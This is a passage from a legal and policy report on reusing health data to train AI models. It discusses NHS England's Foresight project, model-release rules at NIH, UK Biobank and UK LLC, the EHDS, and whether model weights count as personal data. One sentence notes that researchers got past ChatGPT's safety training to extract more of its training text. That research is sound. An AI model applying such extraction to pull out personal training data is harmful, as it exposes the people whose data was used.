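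A patient's surprise at how their data is used does not prove that the use is incompatible, because Article 5(1)(b) treats research with the required safeguards as compatible. The stricter limit came from the directions and the data sharing agreement, which allowed only COVID-19 work. An organisation that went outside them might lack a legal basis for the processing, or break its own notice to patients, even if Article 5(1)(b) on its own allowed the research. medConfidential's criticism of the secrecy is stronger than the argument from surprise, because the public had no clear way of finding out about Foresight from the register.

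The complaint also challenged the claim that the data was harmless because NHS England had removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers before the researchers used it. The science secretary at the time had called it "anonymised". medConfidential pointed out that all of a patient's events remained linked under one code, so someone who knew when a woman had given birth to each of her three children could probably find her record and read the rest. Under the ICO's guidance, such pseudonymised data counts as personal. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford quoted by ZME Science, similarly said that the detail that makes these records useful for AI also makes them hard to anonymise.

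The ICO's conclusions are known mainly through medConfidential, which disagrees with them. According to medConfidential, HDR UK told the ICO that it had made no decisions about access, and the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the controller, which removed the basis for the complaint. The ICO apparently also accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's word for it. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that in September 2025 the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight in response to a request.

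If that account is accurate, the case exposes a weakness in the compatibility test, which depends on a controller that can be asked to justify its purpose. The agreement named 16 universities as controllers, medConfidential blamed HDR UK, and the ICO decided that NHS England was the controller. HDR UK's data centre had approved the project, but in the ICO's view the centre had no duty to show that the project stayed within the purpose.

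#### The preprint and the position in late 2026

In August 2026 members of the project, including current and former HDR UK staff, published a preprint about the model. As medConfidential quotes it, the researchers had trained several versions, one on the full dataset, before they lost access. They had also used the model to predict direct and indirect consequences of COVID-19 for patients whose records were left out of training, and calculated overall measures of its accuracy. They had not yet asked NHS England to check these results for release from the secure system.

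The preprint supports the researchers' claim that they were working on COVID-19, since the outcomes they tested were COVID-19 outcomes. But medConfidential noted from the preprint that a senior HDR UK scientist had coordinated approvals and that people seeking access to the data were told to contact HDR UK's centre first. The group thought this contradicted what HDR UK had told the ICO. It also asked how the organisers could have praised the model in 2025 if no results had left the secure system. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential complained that the team had never submitted the project for approval by the normal route.

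The criticism about results is partly fair. Most of the claims made at the launch were about what the model "could" do, and researchers may talk about their hopes before they publish. NHS England went further, writing that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", which nobody outside the project could check. But the lack of exported results does not show that the model worked badly, since the team had evaluated it inside the system.

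Foresight remains paused, and its weights are still inside NHS England's system, but the rules for the underlying data have changed. Since February 2026, new directions have required NHS England to share the COVID-19 collection of GP records with approved studies for other health research, normally only for participants who have given explicit consent. Three large research programmes, UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England, have applied. Researchers could not use this route to train a model on the whole population, because most people have never joined such a study.

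medConfidential regards the new directions as a broken promise. They are nevertheless a more honest way to change a purpose than stretching the old one, because the government announced the change and made it depend on the agreement of the people concerned. NHS England has also kept to the old limit where no new rule exists. In June 2026 its advisers learned that a dataset on ethnicity, assembled during the pandemic, could not be used for anything except COVID-19. The minutes, in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026), record their disappointment at losing the use of such a rich source. They advised NHS England to look for ways to collect equally good data.

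### Broken purposes, disappointed expectations and lost copies

The Havasupai case is the clearest breach of a stated purpose. Tribe members gave blood for diabetes research, and the migration study went beyond even the broader wording of the consent form. The schizophrenia research is a less clear breach, because it fell within the form's wording but outside what the donors understood they had agreed to.

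UK Biobank's dealings with insurance companies kept to the wording under which people enrolled, but they went against an expectation that UK Biobank had created through its earlier assurance. An access committee that checks a project only against the consent form will miss this kind of problem. It would also need to know what the organisation had said in public before anyone signed, and to ask whether volunteers were likely to have believed it.

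The listing of UK Biobank data for sale in April 2026 was a security failure. The biobank's purpose was not in question, and a more precise consent form would not have prevented the listing. Limits on downloads and checks on the data researchers export would have been more useful.

It is harder to say whether Foresight breached purpose limitation. NHS England broke the spirit, and probably the letter, of its promise to consult doctors, but the evidence does not establish that the researchers pursued a purpose other than COVID-19. Their tests were about the disease, but their model and plans were not limited to it. They may have stayed within the purpose if judged by what they did with the model, but would have exceeded it if judged by what the model can predict. The security measures did work, as the researchers could not take the model away and all use of it stopped when NHS England withdrew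 their access.

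## Rules on taking trained models out of protected health databases

Researchers who train a model on protected health data may want to take it out of the system where they built it so they can publish it, test it in a hospital or license it to a company. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict what happens to the model next. The organisation that keeps the database can still restrict it, because it decides who gets access and can require researchers to sign a contract first.

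### Secure environments and output checks

NHS England keeps Foresight in a secure processing environment, which British researchers usually call a trusted research environment. People can analyse sensitive data there but not take it away. A researcher typically logs in to a virtual desktop that has no open connection to the internet. *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding document written for an EU project, describes isolation and accountability as the basis of such a system. Each project works in a separate copy of the environment, and the operator records who enters and what they move in or out.

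Before anything leaves the protected environment, staff carry out an output check to make sure it reveals nothing about an individual. They know what to look for in a table. If one row shows a single man over 90 with a rare cancer in a small town, his neighbours could work out who he is, so the researcher has to merge some age groups or delete the row. An isolated point on a chart can cause the same problem. Many environments use a simple rule, such as a minimum number of people behind every figure.

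That rule does not work for a file of weights. The file may hold millions of numbers, none of which describes a particular patient, so there is nothing to count. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) concluded that most models are too complex for anyone to check by hand, and that a model is not safe just because a checker sees nothing wrong. Some kinds of model store patient records to make predictions, and others can memorise parts of their training data. A dishonest researcher could also hide data in the file.

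Software can help check models before release. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents SACRO-ML, a set of tools that attack a finished model as an outsider might and measure how much they can infer about the training data. A check before training can also save researchers from building a large model that staff would probably refuse to release. But *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking models as a specialist activity.

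Lehväslaiho and colleagues doubt that staff can properly check everything that open-ended research produces, because that would require experts in every field of medicine. They suggest training researchers to anonymise their own results, giving them automated feedback, and keeping a copy of every export in case doubts arise later. This is sensible for tables but riskier for models, because other people could copy a model's weights before an inspection finds that it reveals patient records.

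All these checks concern the people in the training data, not what a model can be used for, so the hospital's depression model could pass the strictest one and still go to an insurer. Any limit on its purpose would have to come from the terms on which researchers get access.

### The NIH notice on generative models

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, gives researchers access to certain collections of human genomic data only after approving their projects. Approved users accept an agreement that forbids them to share the data or "Data Derivatives" with anyone not named in their access request without NIH's written approval.

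In March 2025 NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), notice NOT-OD-25-081, applied this agreement to generative AI. NIH now counts a generative model that approved users develop with controlled-access data as a Data Derivative, and this includes the model's parameters, meaning its weights. Until NIH issues further guidance, the following terms apply:

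- Approved users may continue to develop generative models with the data if NIH has approved that use.
- They may share a model or its parameters only with collaborators who are also approved users.
- They may not keep the model or its parameters when the project closes, although they may ask to renew an expiring project in order to go on using it.

The notice also reminds researchers that they break the agreement if they enter controlled-access data into a public generative AI tool.

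NIH applies the same conditions to every generative model as to the data, so it does not have to decide whether a particular model's weights reveal anything about anyone. This comes close to limiting the model to the purpose approved for the data, since a project's approval covers both. But NIH's stated concern is that models might leak data, and it did not set out to control their later uses. The notice covers only generative models, so a program that sorts tumours into two types from their genes falls outside it, though the general rule on derivatives might still apply.

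The terms are provisional. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked in May how to prevent leaks while still encouraging innovation. In December, NIH (2025) proposed common requirements for protecting research participants' data and a revision of its genomic data policy.

### British terms, from open to closed

UK Biobank lets researchers do much more with their models. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* explains how its standard contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, applies to them. Researchers own the model they train, including its weights, but must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can make them available to other researchers. They may also give the trained model to third parties on terms they consider reasonable, unless it could

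- retrieve participants' records, in whole or in part
- generate equivalent records, real or synthetic
- otherwise serve as a substitute for working with participants' records.

UK Biobank regards passing on such a model as giving direct access to the data, which the contract forbids. Researchers must decide for themselves whether their model is of this kind. They may not let participants' records get into any publicly available generative model.

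This rule is unusual because it depends on a model's capability, specifically whether the model can replace the database. A model that predicts disease in people outside the database can be shared with anyone if it cannot replace the database. The contract also relies on people complying with it. In one of the cases behind the April 2026 listings, UK Biobank (2026) found that a temporary hospital employee had exported data through a registered researcher's account. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports advice to automatically block all downloads of participants' records, but a filter built to recognise records might not stop a file of model weights.

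UK LLC, which links data from long-running British population studies, never allows AI models to leave its environment. Researchers may not bring in pre-trained models, though UK LLC expects to relax this rule. UK LLC notes that modern models can predict a vast range of medical outcomes, including some that a project has no approval to study. It therefore requires all training and analysis to stay within the scope of the original application, and its staff audit projects. For example, a model trained to predict strokes may well be able to predict dementia too, but researchers would need permission to explore this.

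### The GRAIMATTER recommendations

In 2022 a publicly funded British project called GRAIMATTER drew up recommendations for environments that want to release models. Its team had earlier interviewed people from 14 British and six foreign environments and found that none had mature procedures for this.

The GRAIMATTER recommendations describe two kinds of control and favor neither. With model disclosure control, staff test the model and release it only if they find no identifiable data in it. With model query control, the model may contain personal data, but users can reach it only through a service that returns anonymous results. A project can combine the two methods.

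Before training a model, researchers agree on a method with the environment's staff and sign a declaration. Ethics and data committees weigh the extra risk of releasing the model when they consider the original application. Staff also set aside some of the data, which researchers never see, for simulated attacks on the finished model. The team accepted that a safer model may be less accurate, and reported that its literature search had found no data breach from a trained model.

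GRAIMATTER also covers later uses, though in less detail. A user may have to accept a licence that forbids attacks on the model and any use outside a "permitted purpose", and a new purpose may require an agreement linked to the original approval. In one of the project's scenarios, researchers build a model to help drug users at risk of insolvency, and an employment agency uses it to find out whether an applicant took part in the study. A licence and a technical test would both help here. But the team's example of a permitted purpose, "functions designed to protect members of the public", is so broad that the agency might claim its use qualifies.

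*GRAIMATTER guidelines and resources for AI model access* lists follow-up work that includes RELEASE-AI, a framework presented in 2025. Some environments already have a release procedure. HIC runs one such environment at the University of Dundee, and its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes a risk assessment, which covers the researchers' training and paperwork, followed by a technical review of the model. HIC can refuse release after either step. If the researchers change their plans partway through, the project may need fresh approval.

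### The European Health Data Space

The European Union adopted its European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) in February 2025. Its rules on reusing health data apply from 26 March 2029, and from 26 March 2031 for some types of data, including genetic data and data from clinical trials and research cohorts. Hospitals, registries and biobanks will have to supply data when a national health data access body asks for it. Researchers and companies will apply to this body for a data permit and work with the data in a secure processing environment.

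Article 53 lists the purposes for which an access body may grant a permit. One is scientific research in health or care that aims to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. The article expressly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", and mentions AI systems. Applicants must explain what they intend to do and who will benefit. The permit describes the purpose in detail and lasts no more than ten years, but it can be extended once by up to ten more.

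Article 54 bans using data obtained through a permit to take decisions that harm a person or group, such as refusing them insurance or raising their premiums because of the health data. The ban also covers decisions about job offers, advertising, and the development of harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. An access body can revoke the permit of a user who breaks these rules and exclude the user for up to five years. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An insurer cannot justify a banned use by arguing that its safeguards make up for a weak link between the purposes, as it could at least try to do under the GDPR's compatibility test.

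Users may download only non-personal data, and the access body must review each request. Users can therefore take out a trained model only if the access body accepts that its weights are not personal data.

### An insurer asks for a licence

Suppose a university trains a model on health records and genetic data to predict a person's next medical events and help doctors prevent heart attacks. A year later, an insurer asks to license the model to set premiums for new customers from their medical histories.

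If the data came from NIH, the university would have to refuse to share the model with the insurer, because the model is generative and the insurer is not a collaborator with approved access. The university also could not keep the model after the project closes. If the data came from UK LLC, the university could not have taken the model out at all.

Whether a university can license a model trained on UK Biobank data depends on how the model works. A model that predicts one event after another can produce an entire invented medical history, which is close to the synthetic records that UK Biobank forbids, so the university would probably have to refuse to license it. UK Biobank's terms on AI would let it license a simpler calculator that returns only a risk score. According to YSPH DSDE's *UK Biobank*, a guide for researchers, the biobank no longer accepts applications from insurance companies.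 An insurer could therefore obtain a tool trained on data it cannot apply for.

A trusted research environment that followed GRAIMATTER could prevent the insurer from reusing the model this way if it had released the model under a licence limited to preventing heart attacks. The insurer would then need a new agreement, which a committee could refuse. If staff had tested the model, found it anonymous and allowed its publication without a licence, the insurer could download it.

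Article 54 of the European Health Data Space prohibits processing data "obtained via a data permit" for decisions about insurance premiums. This looks like the strictest of the rules, but the insurer would process only its own customers' data. The university used the permit data to train a model for doctors, which Article 53 allows. If it had agreed the licence with the insurer before training, an access body could argue that it had processed the data for a banned use. That argument is much weaker if the insurer first appears a year later. The access body might still argue that the university had developed a service that may harm individuals, but it would have to show that this was a use of the data and not only of the model.

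An access body can attach specific conditions to a permit, so it could avoid the dispute by forbidding the university to license the model for insurance. The regulation does not require it to do so. When TEHDAS2, the EU project preparing for the new system, announced its guideline on access decisions, Jenina Soimala, who co-wrote it, said that "real cases will inevitably raise new questions".

### Reproducibility and the keepers' reply

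Researchers' main objection to strict rules is that other scientists cannot test a model they cannot obtain. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* argues that a ban on exporting models prevents others from reproducing the research, and *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) repeats the point. NIH's rule on closing projects adds to the problem, because a team may have to delete a model after publishing results based on it. Lehväslaiho and colleagues foresee similar trouble in Europe, where environments must delete a project's data within six months of the permit's expiry. They expect researchers to ask for long extensions so that projects stay open until the main findings are published.

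Keepers can reply that they cannot recall a model once copies circulate, and that other scientists can come to the data instead. UK Biobank offers returned weights to other researchers, UK LLC encourages teams to share code inside its environment, and NIH allows sharing between approved collaborators. UK Biobank also supports open science through its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, which encourages researchers to publish their code, but since 30 April 2026 they have had to check it with an audit tool before posting it on GitHub.

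This is a good reply to a scientist who wants to repeat the original analysis, but it is less helpful to a hospital in another country that wants to know whether the heart model works for its own patients. The hospital needs to run the model on its own records, and it may be unable or unwilling to send them to a foreign database. A version of GRAIMATTER's query control would let it submit records without names and receive only risk scores. Someone would have to pay for the service, and the hospital would still need a legal basis for sending the records. But the keeper would know who was using the model and could cut off an insurer that had registered as a clinic.

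## Whether a trained model is still personal data

Data protection law binds anyone who processes personal data, whereas contracts and permits bind only the people who accept them. But the law covers a trained model only if its weights are personal data. If the weights of the hospital's depression model contain its patients' data, selling the model is further processing. The hospital must then show that the sale is compatible with psychiatric care, the purpose for which it collected the data, and the insurer becomes a controller of the patients' data.

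### What a model retains

A well-trained model captures patterns that hold across many examples, but it may also memorise some of the examples. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) adopts a definition by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, under which a passage is extractable if the model, choosing the most likely next word each time, reproduces it when prompted with the text that preceded it in the training data. Researchers can distinguish memorising from good guessing by planting a random sequence, called a canary, in the training data. A model that later produces the sequence must have memorised it, because nothing else in the data would help it guess.

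*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites earlier research finding that language models memorise more when they are larger and when passages recur in the training data, and that longer prompts draw out more of the memorised text. One team extracted gigabytes of training text from several models and found a way to get more from ChatGPT despite its safety training.

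Further training a general language model on medical texts can sharply raise these rates. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports tests that gave models 50 tokens of a text and measured how often they reproduced 30 tokens of the original. A token is a word or part of a word. On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, the rate was 15.32% for Me-LLaMA, a medical model based on Meta's Llama 2, and 0.10% for Llama 2. On clinical guidelines, the rate was 10.48% for Meditron 7B, another medical version of Llama 2, and 1.23% for Llama 2. Meditron and Llama 2 scored about the same on abstracts of medical articles.

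These figures do not mean that an attacker could identify 15% of the patients. MIMIC-III leaves out patients' names, and hospital notes contain many stock phrases that a model can learn from thousands of patients' records. But Llama 2's low score makes it unlikely that Me-LLaMA was just guessing.

Researchers know less about models trained on coded medical events, such as Foresight. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) noted that the meaning of memorisation was still an open problem for such models. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* proposes prompting the model with the early part of a patient's record and counting the record as memorised if the model produces the rest. Someone who knew a few dates in a neighbour's medical history might learn a diagnosis by prompting the model with them.

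An attacker may only want to find out whether a person's data was in the training set, an attack called membership inference. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training, so the attacker looks for unusual confidence on that person's data. Finding someone in the hospital's recordings would reveal that they had been a psychiatric patient, whereas finding them in a collection of news articles would reveal little. This is probably the main risk with the depression model, since it returns only a score and cannot reproduce what a patient said.

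### The Hamburg thesis

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that large language models store no personal data. Software splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns in training how these fragments relate to one another. The fact that "ller" often follows "Mü" is information about German, not about a woman called Mia Müller. The authority contrasted these fragments with data that the Court of Justice has treated as personal, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which can all be linked to a particular person.

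Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. In its view, people have the right to access or correct a chatbot's inputs and outputs about them, but not the model itself. It also concluded that if a developer breaks the law in training a model, others may still lawfully use it. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view of AI models in general in 2023, comparing them to statistical reports that contain only aggregated conclusions.

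The argument from tokens would also exclude a text file containing a medical report, which is personal data even though none of its letters refers to anyone. What matters is whether someone can recover the information. The HmbBfDI correctly pointed out that a model, unlike an encrypted file, has no key that restores all the original data, but a model can expose one person without reproducing everything it was trained on. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, a law firm's analysis, takes the middle position that a model contains only the few personal details it memorised because they occurred frequently, and that the prompt is the key to them.

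The HmbBfDI had a better argument about effort. Data is personal only if someone is reasonably likely to have the means to identify the person. The authority argued that extracting personal data from a model takes expertise and may be illegal in Germany. An attacker can confirm the result only by comparing it with the training data, which developers seldom publish in full. Without that comparison, a user who receives a plausible sentence about Mia Müller cannot tell whether the model memorised it or made it up.

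The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, considers this out of date. She writes that researchers have extracted personal data from all the important pre-trained language models, and that a chatbot user can sometimes do so just by asking who someone is. She accepts that a model can be anonymous even if extraction is possible, as long as nobody is reasonably likely to identify anyone, but she thinks publicly available general-purpose models fail this test. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats language models as personal data, because most of them memorise at least a small part of their training data.

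The HmbBfDI may have abandoned its thesis. Citing two independent sources, Pesch reports that it expressly did so at a Cologne court hearing on Meta's use of personal data for AI training. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), the authority told Facebook and Instagram users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models. That statement is hard to reconcile with the thesis, though it does not formally withdraw it.

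Opinion in Germany remains divided. The federal data protection authority (BfDI, 2025) opened a consultation in July 2025, warning that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, by two BfDI officials (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), reports that a sixth of the 30 submissions considered language models always anonymous, a sixth considered them never anonymous, and the rest favoured a case-by-case assessment based on risk. More than half of the submissions came from business, so the results are better evidence of what the industry would accept than of how models behave.

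### The EDPB's test

In December 2024, the EDPB adopted a case-by-case approach for the whole EU to deciding whether a trained model is anonymous. It did so in Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's data protection authority had requested. Some models cannot be anonymous because they are designed to provide information about people in the training data. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate that person's voice.

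Any other model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data, so the hospital's model would not be anonymous if it exposed a single patient's data. The assessment covers all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have the model. Authorities may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can access.

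A developer that claims its model is anonymous must be able to prove it. Authorities can examine how the developer selected the data and trained the model, and how the model withstood simulated attacks, although a successful test shows resistance only to the attacks it included. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

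The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks to test. The HmbBfDI had set such attacks aside because they show what was probably in the training set, not what the model stores. Whether the hospital's model is personal data could depend on which view applies, since membership inference is the attack most likely to work on it.

### Personal data for one holder and not for another

The same file may be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice ruled on this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, case C-413/23 P. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments in pseudonymised form to the auditing firm Deloitte, without having told the people who had written them that it would share their data.

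The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because the pseudonyms may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), explains that the SRB still had to inform the people who commented. That duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments, not on whether the data was personal data for Deloitte. The Council's proposed article on pseudonymised data in the Digital Omnibus is also based on each recipient's ability to identify people.

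If the same reasoning applies to weights, the depression model could be personal data for the hospital, which can compare it with the original recordings, but anonymous for a stranger. The insurer has more to work with than a stranger, because it holds the names and recorded calls of its customers, some of whom may have been the hospital's patients. It could run a customer's voice through the model and check for unusually high confidence, which would suggest that the customer's recordings were in the training data.

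The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in draft on 7 July 2026, build on the judgment and update a 2014 opinion. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and no final version had appeared by early December. Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if it contains no unique record of an individual, nobody can link its records to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person from it. Data that fails one of these criteria needs further analysis but is not automatically personal.

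The EDPB's draft would make it harder for the hospital to call its model anonymous. If a holder is reasonably likely to pass data on, and nobody can rule out that the recipient has realistic means of identifying people, the data counts as personal for the transfer and, indirectly, for the holder too. The hospital therefore could not defend the sale by showing that its own staff cannot identify anyone from the weights. It could make the insurer promise not to try, but the draft does not treat a contract as equivalent to a legal prohibition, only as a supplement to technical protection. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster.

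One example in the draft favours developers and supports the HmbBfDI's point about checking results. In it, someone uses a dataset to infer the salaries of a company's employees, but can be confident of getting only one right and cannot tell which. The EDPB does not regard this as identifying anyone. For the same reason, a model that sometimes produces true statements about people among many false ones might not count as identifying anyone, as long as users could not tell which were true.

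### When the training was unlawful

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB considers the consequences when a developer trains a model without a legal basis and wants to keep using or selling it. In the EDPB's view, these depend on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data.

If the hospital had no legal basis for training its model, the weights contain patients' data, and the hospital uses the model in its own clinic, authorities should assess whether training and use serve separate purposes and how far the missing legal basis affects whether the use is lawful. If a controller relies on legitimate interests for the use, the unlawful training counts against it when an authority weighs those interests against people's rights, for instance because people would not expect the use. An order to delete the patients' data would also stop the hospital from processing that data later.

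If the insurer acquires the same model, it must show that its own processing is lawful. The EDPB expects it to have checked appropriately that the hospital did not train the model unlawfully. It should find out where the data came from, whether it originated in a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the patients, the more thorough the check should be. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that these comply with data protection law, but the EDPB warns that such a declaration may not be conclusive.

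The result is different if the hospital makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, so the unlawful training does not affect later use. The HmbBfDI had reached the same result for every language model, whereas the EDPB requires the developer to prove anonymity first. An organisation that broke the law can therefore have more freedom than one that trained lawfully but cannot prove its model is anonymous. The EDPB reduces this advantage by letting authorities act against the training and the anonymisation, including by ordering the model's deletion.

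In its Opinion, the EDPB considered only training that lacked a legal basis. It did not analyse whether purposes are compatible, noting only that Article 6(4) may be relevant and that authorities should assess whether it applies. It therefore did not directly address the case of a hospital that had a legal basis but trained a model for an incompatible purpose. Its reasoning about anonymous models probably still applies there, because the GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, no matter which of its rules the developer broke in training.

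### Whether anonymity ends the original purpose

From this reasoning one can construct a general argument that a purpose does not follow data into an anonymous model:

1. Purpose limitation applies only to personal data.
2. A model is not personal data if nobody is reasonably likely to be able to obtain information from it about people in the training data.
3. The hospital's depression model reveals nothing about its patients.
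4. The hospital can therefore pass the model on for any purpose without breaching purpose limitation.

The GDPR supports the opening premise, but its exclusion of anonymous information applies only once an anonymous model exists. Training and anonymising the model both involve the patients' recordings, and the draft guidelines require a legal basis for anonymisation and, with health data, an Article 9 exception. If the hospital trains the model in order to sell it to an insurer, it is using the recordings for that purpose and has to pass the compatibility test. If it thinks of the sale a year after training, the test no longer applies. To show that the hospital had planned the sale all along, an inspector would need evidence such as a business plan or early correspondence with the insurer.

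Critics could challenge the definition of an anonymous model instead. Under EU case law, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Because the insurer uses the weights to judge its callers, the model would, on this view, be personal data about the callers even if it revealed nothing about the patients.

The EDPB's draft rejects this reasoning with an example. A bank's anonymised loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and the bank applies this finding to a new applicant who was never in the records. The prediction about the applicant is personal data, but that does not make the loan records personal data.

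The draft also offers a test for whether a prediction about someone in the training data comes from their own record. The test compares a model trained on all the data with one trained the same way but without one patient's record. If both models support the same prediction about that patient, the prediction comes from what the patient has in common with other people, not from the record. Developers can aim for this with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model, usually by adding random noise during training. The EDPB's Opinion lists differential privacy as a possible safeguard.

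The depression model would pass the test if it had learned general signs of depression, because it would then work about as well without any particular patient's recording. It would fail if it had mostly memorised individual patients, and it would then also be poor at judging anyone else. Better protection of the patients therefore often goes together with better performance on strangers, so the version that passes is usually the one the insurer would most like to buy. That version can still do the callers all the harm that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier fear.

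A real hospital would have to show that the model reveals nothing about any patient, even to a buyer with its own voice recordings. This may be difficult with a small collection, where a patient with an unusual voice could noticeably influence the model. Under the draft guidelines, even an anonymous model becomes personal data again if improved attacks make identification more than an insignificant risk. The insurer could then be holding health data about the hospital's patients, with no Article 9 exception to justify it.

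If the model does stay anonymous, the conclusion follows. A stricter compatibility test would not change it, because the test does not apply to the sale of an anonymous model.

### Running the model on a caller

Even if the model is anonymous, the GDPR applies again when the insurer runs it on a caller it can identify, as the EDPB's Opinion confirms. The insurer then needs its own purpose, legal basis and Article 9 exception. Pesch notes that the Court of Justice has applied Article 9 to data that reveals sensitive information only indirectly, so the insurer could not avoid the article by renaming the estimate a "vocal stress score".

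Purpose limitation also protects callers whom the insurer recorded before it acquired the model. If the insurer kept those recordings to handle claims, running them through the model to set premiums would be further processing. The insurer would probably fail the compatibility test and need fresh consent, because the two purposes are only weakly linked, the output is health data, and customers could have to pay more. For new calls, the insurer can avoid the test by stating the new purpose before it starts recording.

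Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing them insurance. If such a decision relies on health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must protect the person's rights. It must also give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Having a clerk make the final decision based on an automated score may not remove these duties. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it.

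Callers can also ask what data the insurer holds about them and have errors corrected. Correction works better for a wrong address than for a model's estimate. If the model gives a 70% probability of depression and the caller is well, the estimate is not clearly false, since three in ten people with that score would be expected to be well. The caller could insist that the insurer record a doctor's opinion, but might have to disclose medical records to a company that had no right to them.

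## Fine-tuning a general model for a new task

The insurer in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example buys a model that already estimates what it wants to know. A company that wants to estimate something else can often take a general model that someone else has published and adapt it with a small dataset of its own. Most of the adapted model's ability comes from the data used to train the general model, but the company that adapts it chooses the new task.

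### Why a small dataset is enough

A neural network analyses a photograph in layers. Early layers respond to lines and edges, and later layers combine these into features such as a blood vessel or a spot of bleeding. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it has to learn all of this from its training data. Fine-tuning starts with weights that already produce useful features, so the network mainly has to learn from the new data which features go with the new answer.

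RETFound, the retinal model whose developers left its later tasks open, is a well-documented example. Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*. They took a network already trained on about 1.4 million everyday photographs and trained it further on eye images, making one model from 904,170 colour photographs and another from 736,442 cross-sectional scans of the retina. Most of the images came from 37,401 patients with diabetes who attended Moorfields Eye Hospital in London between 2000 and 2022, and the rest came from public collections. During training, three quarters of each photograph was hidden and the network had to fill it in, which taught it where vessels and the optic nerve usually lie.

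To adapt the model, the RETFound team discarded the part that redraws images and kept the encoder, which converts an image into 1,024 numbers. They attached a small classifier and trained the two together on labelled images. A few labels are enough partly because the classifier is much smaller than the encoder. A simple yes-or-no classifier that takes 1,024 numbers has 1,025 weights to learn, whereas the encoder has roughly 300 million. Some developers freeze the encoder and train only the classifier. The RETFound team adjusted both, but the encoder needed only small changes.

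One task was to predict which patients with the "wet" form of macular degeneration in one eye would develop it in the other within a year. The researchers had 1,566 suitable patients and trained on about 860 of them. The AUC was 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Other versions predicted conditions elsewhere in the body up to three years ahead, using hospital admission records as labels. With photographs as input, the AUC was 0.79 for heart failure, 0.75 for stroke, 0.74 for heart attacks and 0.67 for Parkinson's disease. With a tenth of the labelled data, RETFound still outperformed rival models at predicting heart failure and heart attacks. Building the model took eight high-end processors two weeks, but adapting it took one cheaper processor about 70 minutes per 1,000 images.

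The predictions about the rest of the body are weaker than they look. The stroke model's AUC fell by 0.16, to little better than guessing, when the team tested it on UK Biobank participants, who differed in age and ethnic background and were photographed with different cameras. Age also explains part of the result for heart attacks. When the patients were on average 5.3 years older than the healthy group, a formula that used only age had an AUC of 0.63. RETFound's performance stayed stable when the age gap narrowed, so the model had learned something about disease as well. Such a model is too weak for a doctor to rely on for a single patient, but an insurer that prices thousands of policies may still profit from it.

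A general model can work on a disease that was absent from its original training data. *Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning for Histopathological Detection of HNSCC* tested a medical model this way on tissue from a type of head and neck cancer. With its weights unchanged, the model consistently outperformed a network trained on everyday photographs, and a limited number of labelled cases was enough for competitive results.

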